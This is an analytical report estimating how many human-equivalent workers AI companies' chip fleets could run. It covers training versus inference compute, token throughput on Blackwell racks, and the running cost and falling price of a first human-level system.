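Only OpenAI's split of compute between serving customers and research and development is known with much confidence. In 2025 about half went to each, whereas in 2024 research and development had the larger share. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI therefore had somewhat under 900,000 H100e serving customers at the end of 2025. Most of its research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI has found the same pattern at other AI companies. At OpenAI, at least, experiments took far more than the tenth of compute that Inference Magazine guessed.

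Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so less than half went to serving customers. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes serving its Gemini models to companies. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that about 40 percent of Google's total compute went to training at DeepMind. Epoch AI finds these two figures hard to reconcile because together they leave very little for Google's advertising systems and consumer products. Analysts estimate that about half of Meta's chips run recommendation systems, but there is no good public estimate of how its AI lab divides its share of the chips.

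### One training run compared with a fleet

Final training runs use only part of a developer's research compute, so the chips that train a model can be a very small part of the developer's fleet. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

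Suppose that a run takes exactly 10^26 operations and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40 percent of it, the number of chips is

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

Anthropic started 2026 with about 1.19 million H100e, 41 times what the run needed. In May it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, with about 280,000 H100e, and Amazon's Indiana campus grew by about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. If Anthropic also kept everything it already had, it had at least 1.67 million H100e by the summer, or 58 times what the run needed. The true figure was probably higher, because Anthropic also rented part of Colossus 2. Its spending also points to a higher figure, since it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

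An estimate that counts only the training chips, like Davidson's figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4, would thus be 40 to 60 times too low for such a model if Anthropic used its whole fleet. This ratio depends on how the company trained the model. With 8-bit arithmetic and the same chip utilization, the run would need about half as many H100e, and the ratio would double. If Anthropic finished the run in 30 days, it would need about 96,000 H100e, and its fleet at the start of the year would be only 12 times as large.

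Other developers have used a much larger share of their chips for a training run. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. On the same assumptions, this run would occupy 145,000 H100e for 100 days, more than half of the 276,000 in the completed Colossus 1. Counting only the training chips would have given a roughly correct estimate of how many copies of a model a company could run if the company had few other chips.

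The ratio also depends on how much computation it takes to train human-level AI. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 290,000 H100e for 100 days, around a sixth of Anthropic's fleet in mid-2026. Karnofsky's run of 10^30 operations would need 290 million for the same 100 days, more than ten times all the chips sold by the end of 2025. If training takes that much, the developer will have to use nearly every chip it can get, so the number of training chips will be close to the size of the fleet. If human-level models need no more training than recent Claude models, most of the overhang will be in chips that weren't used to train them.

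### Which chips a developer could use

A fleet of 1.67 million H100e is small compared with the world's total, so an estimate of the number of copies also depends on whose chips it includes. The three relevant pools are the chips a developer already controls, those it could rent, and all the AI chips in the world.

The chips a developer controls include those it rents long term as well as those it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, often on contracts that last several years. Under those contracts, the developer can stop one model and load another. It has less freedom with the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer its models to their own customers. The developer may be unable to move these chips to its own research, although the cloud company could load the new model on them and sell access to it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the size of the fleet changes by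 about 10 to 25 percent depending on how one counts these chips.

The rentable pool is larger but harder to measure. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shows that a developer can obtain a large data center even from a direct competitor. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Blackwell chips worth about 280,000 H100e, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for typical long-term contracts in August 2025. A developer with enough money can therefore rent chips, but at high prices and in the hundreds of thousands rather than many millions.

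New chips would add to this within months. If the trend in sales has continued, a developer that outbid everyone else for a fifth of one quarter's output would get about 2 million H100e, more than Anthropic's known total in mid-2026. The developer would still have to wait for the chips to be installed.

The world pool, with roughly 40 million H100e running by late 2026 if the trend has held, overstates the compute available to a single company that keeps its model to itself. A commenter on the forum post *Counting AGIs* described cases in which it becomes the right measure, such as somebody leaking the weights or several developers succeeding at about the same time. After a leak, anyone with suitable chips could run the model, and the number of copies would depend on who obtained the file. Owners in China, for example, would have about a tenth of the world's compute. If several developers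 succeed, each can fill its own fleet with copies of its model, and the relevant total is the sum of those fleets. For the five developers in the table, that sum was about 6 million H100e at the end of 2025.

Published estimates do not always make clear which pool of chips they cover. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates how many agents the chips produced worldwide from 2025 through 2027 could run. That total is a reasonable measure of what AI could do for the whole economy, but it is far higher than the number of agents one company could start on the day it finished a model.

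The distinction may matter less in a few years, because the leading developers are growing faster than the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. More recent data fit this only partly, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year but OpenAI's only threefold. Chips also get cheaper, so both companies' computing power should grow somewhat faster than their spending. If they come to control most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the industry more than doubles its investment each year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch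 AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

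## How many human-equivalent workers a fleet could run

The number of human-equivalent workers a fleet could run is the number of tokens its chips can produce in a day divided by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day. Neither number is well known. For the same chips and model, daily token output varies by a factor of 40 with the length of the text the model has to read. Published values for the tokens equivalent to a person's working day differ by a factor of more than 30.

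### What limits a chip that runs a model

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt, which includes the customer's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. The whole prompt is available at once, so the chips can process thousands of its tokens in parallel, as they do in training, and the speed of their arithmetic limits how fast this stage runs.

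In the second stage, decoding, the model writes the answer. The chips have to fetch the weights again for every token, so writing speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data from its memory to its arithmetic units.

Customers served in one batch share each fetch of the model's weights, but copies of the model working on different tasks have different key-value caches (KV caches). A KV cache stores the model's intermediate results for the text it has read. It grows with every token, and the chips must fetch all of it to generate the next one. A long context (all the text the model is currently working with) therefore takes up both memory and bandwidth.

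For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token. At half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 500 gigabytes, which all the copies on a set of chips can share. Each copy also needs its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed. The cache takes about 0.28 gigabytes for an 8,000-token prompt and about 4.5 gigabytes for a 128,000-token prompt.

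### How many tokens the newest chips could produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI used these limits to estimate how many tokens per second the world's Blackwell chips could generate. It assumed that all 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72, and that each user got at least 35 tokens per second.

Suppose one GB200 rack serves B users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. For each user, the rack's arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond to process the prompt and another 0.5 to generate the answer. The rack must also fetch the model's weights from memory once for each of the 1,000 tokens in an answer. At 576 terabytes per second, each fetch takes 0.868 milliseconds, for a total of 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users. Fetching the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier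 tokens, adds 0.5 milliseconds per user.

The rack can do the arithmetic for one batch's prompts while it fetches data for another batch's answers. The total time is then roughly whichever of the two jobs takes longer:

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

With 100 users, fetching takes 919 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 150. The rack writes 100,000 tokens in those 919 milliseconds, or about 109,000 per second. With 869 users, fetching and arithmetic both take about 1.3 seconds, and output reaches 667,000 tokens per second. Adding more users beyond that makes each one wait longer without increasing total output.

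Providers can also use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. This can triple the speed of generating output when bandwidth is the bottleneck. It doesn't speed up processing input, so Epoch AI estimates the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times.

Real chips do not reach their theoretical speeds, so Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 measured runs from a public SemiAnalysis benchmark of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, chips achieved 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This reduced the estimate for a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The results for all the chips together are below, with the output per chip calculated from the totals.

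| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 5,900 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 1,800 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 150 |

From the first row to the last, the number of tokens read per token written rises 16-fold, but output falls 40-fold. The drop in output is larger because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the compute needed to read a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length.

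The adjusted model is probably a fair guide to such racks, but it is imprecise in places. The largest test systems were much smaller than a full rack. Before the adjustment, the theory overestimated measured speeds fivefold on average, although by less at high output. The totals also exclude about 60 percent of the world's AI computing power.

### The memory objection

The effect of long prompts matters for a 2024 estimate of how many copies of a model the hardware could run. In the post that predicted an extreme compute overhang, devrandom used Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as an example. An H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens per second with it. If a copy needs 40 tokens per second, each chip can run 50 copies, and the roughly 24,000 chips in Meta's training cluster can run 1.2 million. devrandom assumed that the same ratio would hold for a human-level model.

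One commenter objected that this treated processing speed as the main constraint when memory was already the tighter one. Copies can share the weights, but each needs its own working memory. The commenter thought a human-level model might need something like 100 trillion parameters, to roughly match the brain. If each copy's working memory were just 1 percent of the size of the weights, a million copies would need on the order of ten million chips. That estimate is correct. At one byte per parameter, each copy would need a terabyte of working memory, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a million copies would need about 12.5 million H100s.

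Another participant replied that writing a token was in practice only three to ten times less efficient than reading one, since API prices for the two differed by about that much. The objector answered that the prices reflected the most common requests at the time. A short factual question requires the model to keep very little in memory, so a provider can process many such requests together.

Epoch AI's figures show that the objector was right that a number of copies means little without a context length. Epoch AI's result for short prompts, about 2,300 tokens per second per H100-equivalent, is close to devrandom's 2,000. If output fell by a factor of 40, as it does in Epoch AI's long-prompt case, the training cluster would support 30,000 copies instead of 1.2 million.

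On the other hand, a model like Kimi K2.6 would need far fewer than ten million chips for a million copies. Its notes for a 128,000-token context take up 0.9 percent as much memory as its weights, almost exactly the objector's ratio. But its weights take up 500 gigabytes, not 100 terabytes, so the notes are about 200 times smaller than the objector supposed. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and the notes of nearly 2,900 copies, so about 350 racks, or 25,000 chips, could hold the notes of a million. Those chips could not run all million copies at a useful speed on long prompts, but in Epoch AI's model, that is mostly because of the computation needed to read the prompts, not a lack of memory for the notes.

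Developers have also had time to design around the problem. Kimi K2.6 stores its notes in a compressed form, so comparing tokens during writing takes three or four times as much computation, but the chips have to fetch far less data. That is a good trade when bandwidth is scarce. Nobody yet knows how large the first human-level model will be. If it does need 100 trillion parameters and its notes grow in proportion, the objection regains most of its force.

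### Agents that keep their notes

Epoch AI's long case probably understates how much agent work the chips could do because, for simplicity, it treats every request as new, with the model reading 128,000 tokens and writing 1,000. A coding agent instead reads a file, issues a command, gets the result and continues with the same context plus a few new lines. If the chips have cached the earlier context, the model only needs to read the new lines.

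*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark of such coding sessions, with contexts of up to a million tokens. In these sessions, the chips could reuse more than 95 percent of the earlier text from the cache. According to the paper, long, multi-step agent sessions now dominate the work that providers' chips do.

As a rough calculation, suppose that reading takes almost no compute, so that output depends only on how quickly the chips can fetch the cached notes. At 30 percent of its peak memory bandwidth, a rack fetches about 170 terabytes per second. Each token requires fetching 4.5 gigabytes of notes, so a rack could write about 38,000 tokens per second, and all 48,000 racks could write about 1.8 billion. That is between three and four times Epoch AI's figure of 500 million for prompts of this length, and speculative decoding might raise it further. A rack could run about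 1,100 active agents at 35 tokens per second each, and their notes would fill less than half of its memory, leaving room for the notes of agents waiting for a program to finish.

The number of agents a fleet could run also depends heavily on the kind of chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports results on agent tasks that Nvidia published in June 2026. One GB300 could serve 57.5 agents at once, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 an H200 could serve, although it does only two to three times as many 8-bit operations per second. The H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million agents.

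These results come from a vendor that had good reason to tune its hardware well. Forkast reported in August that GB300 systems had reached 91,507 agents per megawatt, with each agent getting 20 tokens per second. A system of AMD chips reached 3,551, but the testing firm, Artificial Analysis, had set it up without AMD's help, so the chips may be capable of more. Even so, two fleets with equal H100e counts can differ greatly in how many agents they can run, and a fleet of older chips will run far fewer. *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027's scenario of rapid AI progress, allowed for this by switching from processing power to memory bandwidth when estimating how many research agents a company could run.

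### What one worker amounts to in tokens

The simplest way to define a worker is by thinking speed. People speak and type much less than they think, so in 2025 Epoch AI started from an estimate that people think at about 380 words per minute. Over eight hours, that is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. This measure is easy to apply to any fleet, but it assumes that a token from a model is worth as much as a token of human thought. A model might fill several pages before it gives up on an approach that a person might reject at once.

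A better comparison uses tasks that both people and models have done. METR, a research group that evaluates what AI systems can do, has timed people on software tasks such as finding a bug in a program. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in autumn 2025, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day corresponds to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which is 3 to 33 times the estimate based on thinking speed.

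The task measure seems more trustworthy because it compares models and humans on finished work. But it covers only software tasks that the model could already do. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while doing the same job. On a task at the edge of its ability, a model might use far more than a million tokens per human hour, and if the task is beyond its ability, more tokens won't help.

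A third measure compares a fleet's FLOP/s with the brain's instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. For running one copy, Karnofsky used a figure ten times lower and Davidson used a figure ten times higher. The brain's FLOP/s is a poor guide to what language models need. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 took 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At human thinking speed, about 8.4 tokens per second, GPT-5 would need 0.8 to 5 trillion FLOP/s, a few hundred to a thousand times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. A human-level model might need much more than GPT-5, but there is no particular reason for it to need as much as a brain.

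The last method counts hours. Li and Bye treat an agent as one model session that never stops. It runs 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. This method ignores the agent's speed and the quality of its work, but its results can be compared with those of the other methods. A session that writes 35 tokens per second produces about 3 million tokens a day. That equals roughly 13 workers by thinking speed and between 0.4 and 4 by the task measure, so 4.2 is near the upper end of the task range.

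### Seven million workers at OpenAI

Epoch AI used the first two of these measures to estimate how many workers OpenAI's chips could have supplied in 2025. The company was then thought to have about 1.1 million H100e, of which about 480,000 served customers. Allowing for idle time and waiting on memory, those chips could do about 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, they could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

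A second estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for companies that used the models through OpenAI's API brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion, which is plausible given that Google had reported about 35 trillion a day for its own models.

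Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. Dividing it by the tokens GPT-5 needed on the timed tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two measures because it did not know how many human tokens a GPT-5 token is worth. Its median estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so the median is only a rough centre. The estimate describes how much work the hardware could supply on tasks GPT-5 could do. OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, because GPT-5 could do only some of their work.

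Epoch AI contrasted this with the brain-based method. If chips do 10^25 operations in a day and a brain does 10^15 per second, the chips match about 100,000 brains. The article describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller. Even 70 overstates the gap, because the calculation has the brains working around the clock, while the token measures are based on an eight-hour day. If the brains also worked eight hours a day, the chips would match about 350,000 workers, which is 20 times fewer than 7 million and just below the bottom of the interval.

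### An earlier attempt to count AGIs

Before there were good data on chip sales and serving speeds, people had to build such estimates from training runs. The most thorough attempt was a 2024 forum post that set out to count the first AGIs, meaning systems able to do virtually anything a human professional can. Its authors assumed that a developer would have about as much computing power for running the model as it had used to train it over 100 days. They then tried several ways of estimating what one AGI would need. For an AGI trained in 2030, four of them gave these results:

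| Method | Basis | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Training compute and compute per token stay in the same ratio as for GPT-4 | About 130,000 |
| Flat cost | GPT-4's estimated traffic in 2024, scaled up with the size of training runs | 6.1 billion |
| Brain | 10^15 FLOP/s per AGI | 22 million |
| Chips | 102 million H100e, each writing 2.56 tokens per second | 20 to 225 million |

The chip method was the closest to Epoch AI's later approach. It started from an estimate that an H100 could write 256 tokens per second with GPT-4, and assumed that a 2030 model would have 100 times as many parameters and run 100 times more slowly. The range in the last row reflects different definitions of a worker, from a typist's 52 words per minute to the 10 words per second that Davidson had used. If future chips made better use of their memory bandwidth, the range would rise to between 65 million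 and 750 million workers.

The first two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 50,000. The first uses a fixed ratio, so an AGI that takes more compute to train takes proportionally more to run, and the number of AGIs never changes. The second assumes that running an AGI in 2030 takes no more compute than running GPT-4 did, so the number of copies grows with the size of training runs. The paper calls the first assumption hard to justify. The second is also hard to believe, unless better algorithms offset all the growth in model size.

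A fifth method allowed for the possibility that an early AGI would work laboriously, making mistakes and correcting them, and so need many more tokens than a person for the same result. The authors called the adjustment capability per token and tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Their printed formula has it upside down. It divides the compute by the product of inference per AGI and capability per token, so a less capable model would yield more AGIs. The correct version is

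number of AGIs = compute × capability per token ÷ inference per AGI

The table follows the correct version. At a capability of 0.001, for example, the brain method's estimate falls from 22 million AGIs to about 21,000. With the lowest value, the four methods give between one and about 61,000 AGIs.

The paper concluded that the first population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, and most of its methods gave estimates in the upper part of that range. Better data have since replaced most of its inputs, including the one that relied most on guesswork. If a human working day is 240,000 tokens of thought and GPT-5 needed 0.8 to 8 million tokens for the same work, GPT-5's capability per token was 0.03 to 0.3 times a human's. That is at or near the top of the range the paper considered, at least for software tasks that GPT-5 could complete.

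### From tokens to workers

Epoch AI's output figures can now be turned into workers. At 500 million tokens per second, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 would write 43 trillion tokens in a day of 86,400 seconds. If a worker's day takes 8 million tokens, that is about 5 million workers. If it takes 0.8 million, it is 54 million, and at human thinking speed it is 180 million. The same calculation for all three prompt lengths gives:

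| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Workers at 8 million tokens a day | Workers at 0.8 million | Workers at 240,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 5 million | 54 million | 180 million |
| 25,000 | 65 million | 650 million | 2.2 billion |
| 8,000 | 220 million | 2.2 billion | 7.2 billion |

The range of 5 to 54 million workers, in the top row under the task measure, is a more plausible starting point than the 7.2 billion in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. To reach 7.2 billion, every worker would have to work from short prompts and waste no tokens. Most office work requires keeping a lot of material in mind, and the timed tasks suggest that models use more tokens than people. Keeping the notes between steps might raise the lower range three- or fourfold.

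This is the output of about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time, spread over many owners, so one company would have much less. Anthropic had at least 1.67 million H100e by the summer of 2026, about a fifth of the processing power of the Blackwell chips in the calculation. If its chips had served a model as well as the Blackwell chips, it could have run between 1 and 11 million workers on long prompts. This estimate is rough because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, to which Epoch AI did not apply its model. It agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's figure of 7 million for OpenAI, which came from a different method.

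In its May article, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold per year. At that pace, the 5 to 54 million human-equivalent workers of late 2025 would become 18 to 184 million by the end of 2026. Li later estimated that the capacity to run agents was growing 4.6-fold per year, which would give somewhat more.

Li and Bye looked further ahead, using forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, because this memory limits how many AI chips can be made. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips the memory would allow and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. With today's most capable models, the agents would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once, matching the hours of 8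 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Some of these chips may go into use late, because companies also have to build data centers for them.

In Li and Bye's estimates, changing only the model changes the result by a factor of 11 to 57. The conversion from Epoch AI's figures has the same weakness, because it assumes a human-level model that takes as little compute to run as Kimi K2.6. That model was already behind the leaders when Epoch AI chose it, with a score of 152 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, 8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By November 2026 the record was 174, which Bogaart and colleagues credit to Claude Fable 5.2.

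At any given time, more capable models have tended to cost more to run. GPT-5.5 sold for 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Moonshot sells Kimi nearly at cost, in which case GPT-5.5 cost almost four times as much to serve. If a human-level model cost four times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, the estimate of 5 to 54 million workers would fall to 1.4 to 14 million. If it cost 100 times as much, the same 3.4 million chips could run between 54,000 and 540,000 workers.

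## What the first human-level system would cost to run

Most of these estimates use the running costs of existing models. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a reason the first human-level system might cost much more to run.

Developers can improve a model by training it more or by letting it use more computation on each task (inference scaling). OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, did better on a difficult mathematics test the more computation it used on each question.

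Suppose a developer reaches human level mainly by using more inference per task. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the developer's existing chips can run only 1 percent as many copies as they could of an equally capable model that got its ability from training. Each task could also cost up to 100 times as much, perhaps more than a person would charge for it. At that cost, the developer could not run copies at a large profit and use the money to buy chips for more. Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, thinks this might give policymakers and safety researchers some time with human-level systems before they transformed society.

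The loss could also be in speed. Amodei expects instances that work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If each had to think 100 times as long about everything, it would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed. The fleet's daily output would fall by the same factor whichever form the loss took.

Using a hundred times as much computation on the hardest tasks can raise the total by much less than a hundredfold, because the user can choose how much to use on each task. If 5 percent of a job needed 100 times the usual computation and the rest needed no extra, the whole job would take about six times as much.

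### Why developers might take the expensive route

Ord's argument depends on inference scaling contributing more than further training. In 2025 he pointed to reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest practical gains, possibly because developers were running out of good text. He also doubted that reinforcement learning could make up for this. He estimated from the charts OpenAI published with o1 that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference.

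Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. But it treats the 10,000 figure with caution, because Ord had to read slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scales than o1's, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in compute.

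Developers have sometimes paid heavily for a first result. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of short visual puzzles. The paper also found that the cost of running the best models of the day on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold per year.

### The price of a worker sets the number of workers

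One can get from the cost of a human-equivalent worker to the number of workers without counting tokens:

number of workers = daily cost of the fleet ÷ daily cost of one worker

Anthropic's fleet of at least 1.67 million H100e costs about $58 million a day at $1.45 per H100e-hour, the middle of the range for long-term contracts in August 2025. A software engineer at $120 an hour, the rate Ord uses, costs $960 for an eight-hour day. If an AI worker costs the same as the engineer, the fleet can run about 60,000 of them. At 100 times the engineer's cost, it can run about 600, and at 3 percent of the engineer's cost, about 2 million.

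The same calculation for the 40 million H100e that may have been running worldwide by late 2026 gives about 1.4 million workers at the engineer's price, and 14,000 at 100 times that price. So a human-level system that costs more than human labour cannot have a large fleet overhang, at least at current chip prices. There could still be enough copies to matter a great deal to a single AI company. Sixty thousand extra researchers would be a huge addition, and the company might pay more than the going wage for 600 who were better than anyone it could hire.

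### Longer tasks and more expensive tasks

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord tried to estimate how close today's models are to costing as much as people, using a chart by METR. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against the spending allowed per task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly rate.

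At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, but the rate rose steeply near the limit of what each could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, almost three times the engineer's rate. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that useful applications would fall further behind METR's headline trend. He warned that METR seemed to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of o1, so the true costs might be several times lower.

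Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people often confuse two reasons for rising bills. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he separates spending more because the tasks are longer from spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a model spends $1 on a task that takes an engineer an hour, and its successor spends $8 on one that takes eight hours. The bill has risen eightfold, but both models cost less than 1 percent as much as the engineer. Developers can keep making that kind of progress without AI becoming uncompetitive. If the successor instead spent $40 on the one-hour task, its cost would be much closer to the engineer's, and the developer could not repeat such an increase many times before AI became uncompetitive.

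Greenblatt expects a model's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do, and then faster beyond some length. As an example for work that is easy to check, he suggests that eight times the inference might allow tasks twice as long. Each doubling of task length would then make the model four times as expensive relative to a person. A model that started at 3 percent of human cost could take on tasks nearly six times as long before it cost as much as a person.

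He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from better models completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But his graphs use invented data, which he labels as fake, to illustrate what he expects.

METR's public records of individual runs mostly support him. Successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon typically cost about 3 percent of what a person would cost, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Ord's figures are much higher because he divides the maximum budget per task by the time horizon. That budget has to cover the longest and most expensive tasks the model sometimes completes, which are several times longer than the horizon. The 3 percent figure is probably somewhat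 too low, since models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks, but this bias would not easily hide a steep trend.

A cost of 3 percent of the engineer's pay also fits the fleet estimates. If Anthropic's chips could run 1 to 11 million AI workers, each would cost $5 to $58 a day, or 0.5 to 6 percent of the engineer's pay. If the first human-level system needed 100 times as much inference per task as today's models, it would cost three times as much as the engineer, and the fleet could run about 20,000 workers. To cost 100 times as much as a person, the system would need more than 3,000 times as much inference per task as today's models.

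### How much training extra inference can replace

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) measured how well developers can substitute inference for training. He did the work as a fellow with the technical governance team at MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute. MIRI has proposed an international ban on large training runs, and such a ban would be easy to get around if inference could fully replace training.

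On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, he compared models trained on about 10^25 operations with models trained on a tenth as much. The first group needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent, and the second needed 1.6 million. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which would be 25 times as much, but his token counts give a factor of 14. The difference in computation may be smaller still, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and need less computation per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenth of the training compute means about a third of the parameters, so 14 times as many tokens would take only four or five times as much computation. This wide range, from 4.5 to 25, includes Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a roughly one-for-one trade, which would be a factor of about 10.

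Under Ord's argument, this exchange rate affects how early the first human-level system could arrive. At one for one, 100 times more inference replaces 100 times more training. Developers increased the compute they used to train language models about fivefold per year from 2020 to 2024, and a hundredfold increase would take almost three years at that pace. At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate, 100 times more inference replaces about 27 times more training, or two years of growth. Inference scaling could therefore bring the first human-level system, which would be expensive to run, forward by two or three years, while the cheap version would still arrive about when it would have otherwise.

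A developer can gain only so much like this. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off once models had used a certain number of tokens, although newer models scored higher at the same budget and could usually use larger ones. Ord also notes that existing techniques tend to reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help, although o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. If a model's plateau is below human level, the developer has to train a better model.

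Substituting extra inference for training compute also works best on tasks where somebody can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained as much or more. A human-level model also has to do long tasks with no clear answer, where extra inference is least likely to make up for missing training. A system that relied on extra inference would therefore probably match people in programming well before it matched them in management.

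### How quickly the price falls

Even if the first human-level system is very expensive to run, it will not stay that way. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI how the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed over three years. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. It fell 16- to 19-fold per year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

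In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

Running costs fall for several reasons at once. As Epoch AI explains, developers can train a smaller model on a large model's best reasoning, which is called distillation. Engineers also find ways to produce each token with less computation, models learn to reason in fewer tokens, and chips get cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27 percent. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold per year.

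If a system costs m times as much as a person and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, it reaches the same price after

t = ln(m) ÷ ln(f) years

If a system costs 100 times as much as a person and its cost falls 13-fold each year, it would match the person's cost in ln(100) ÷ ln(13) = 4.61 ÷ 2.56, or about 1.8 years. A system that costs three times as much as a person would take about five months.

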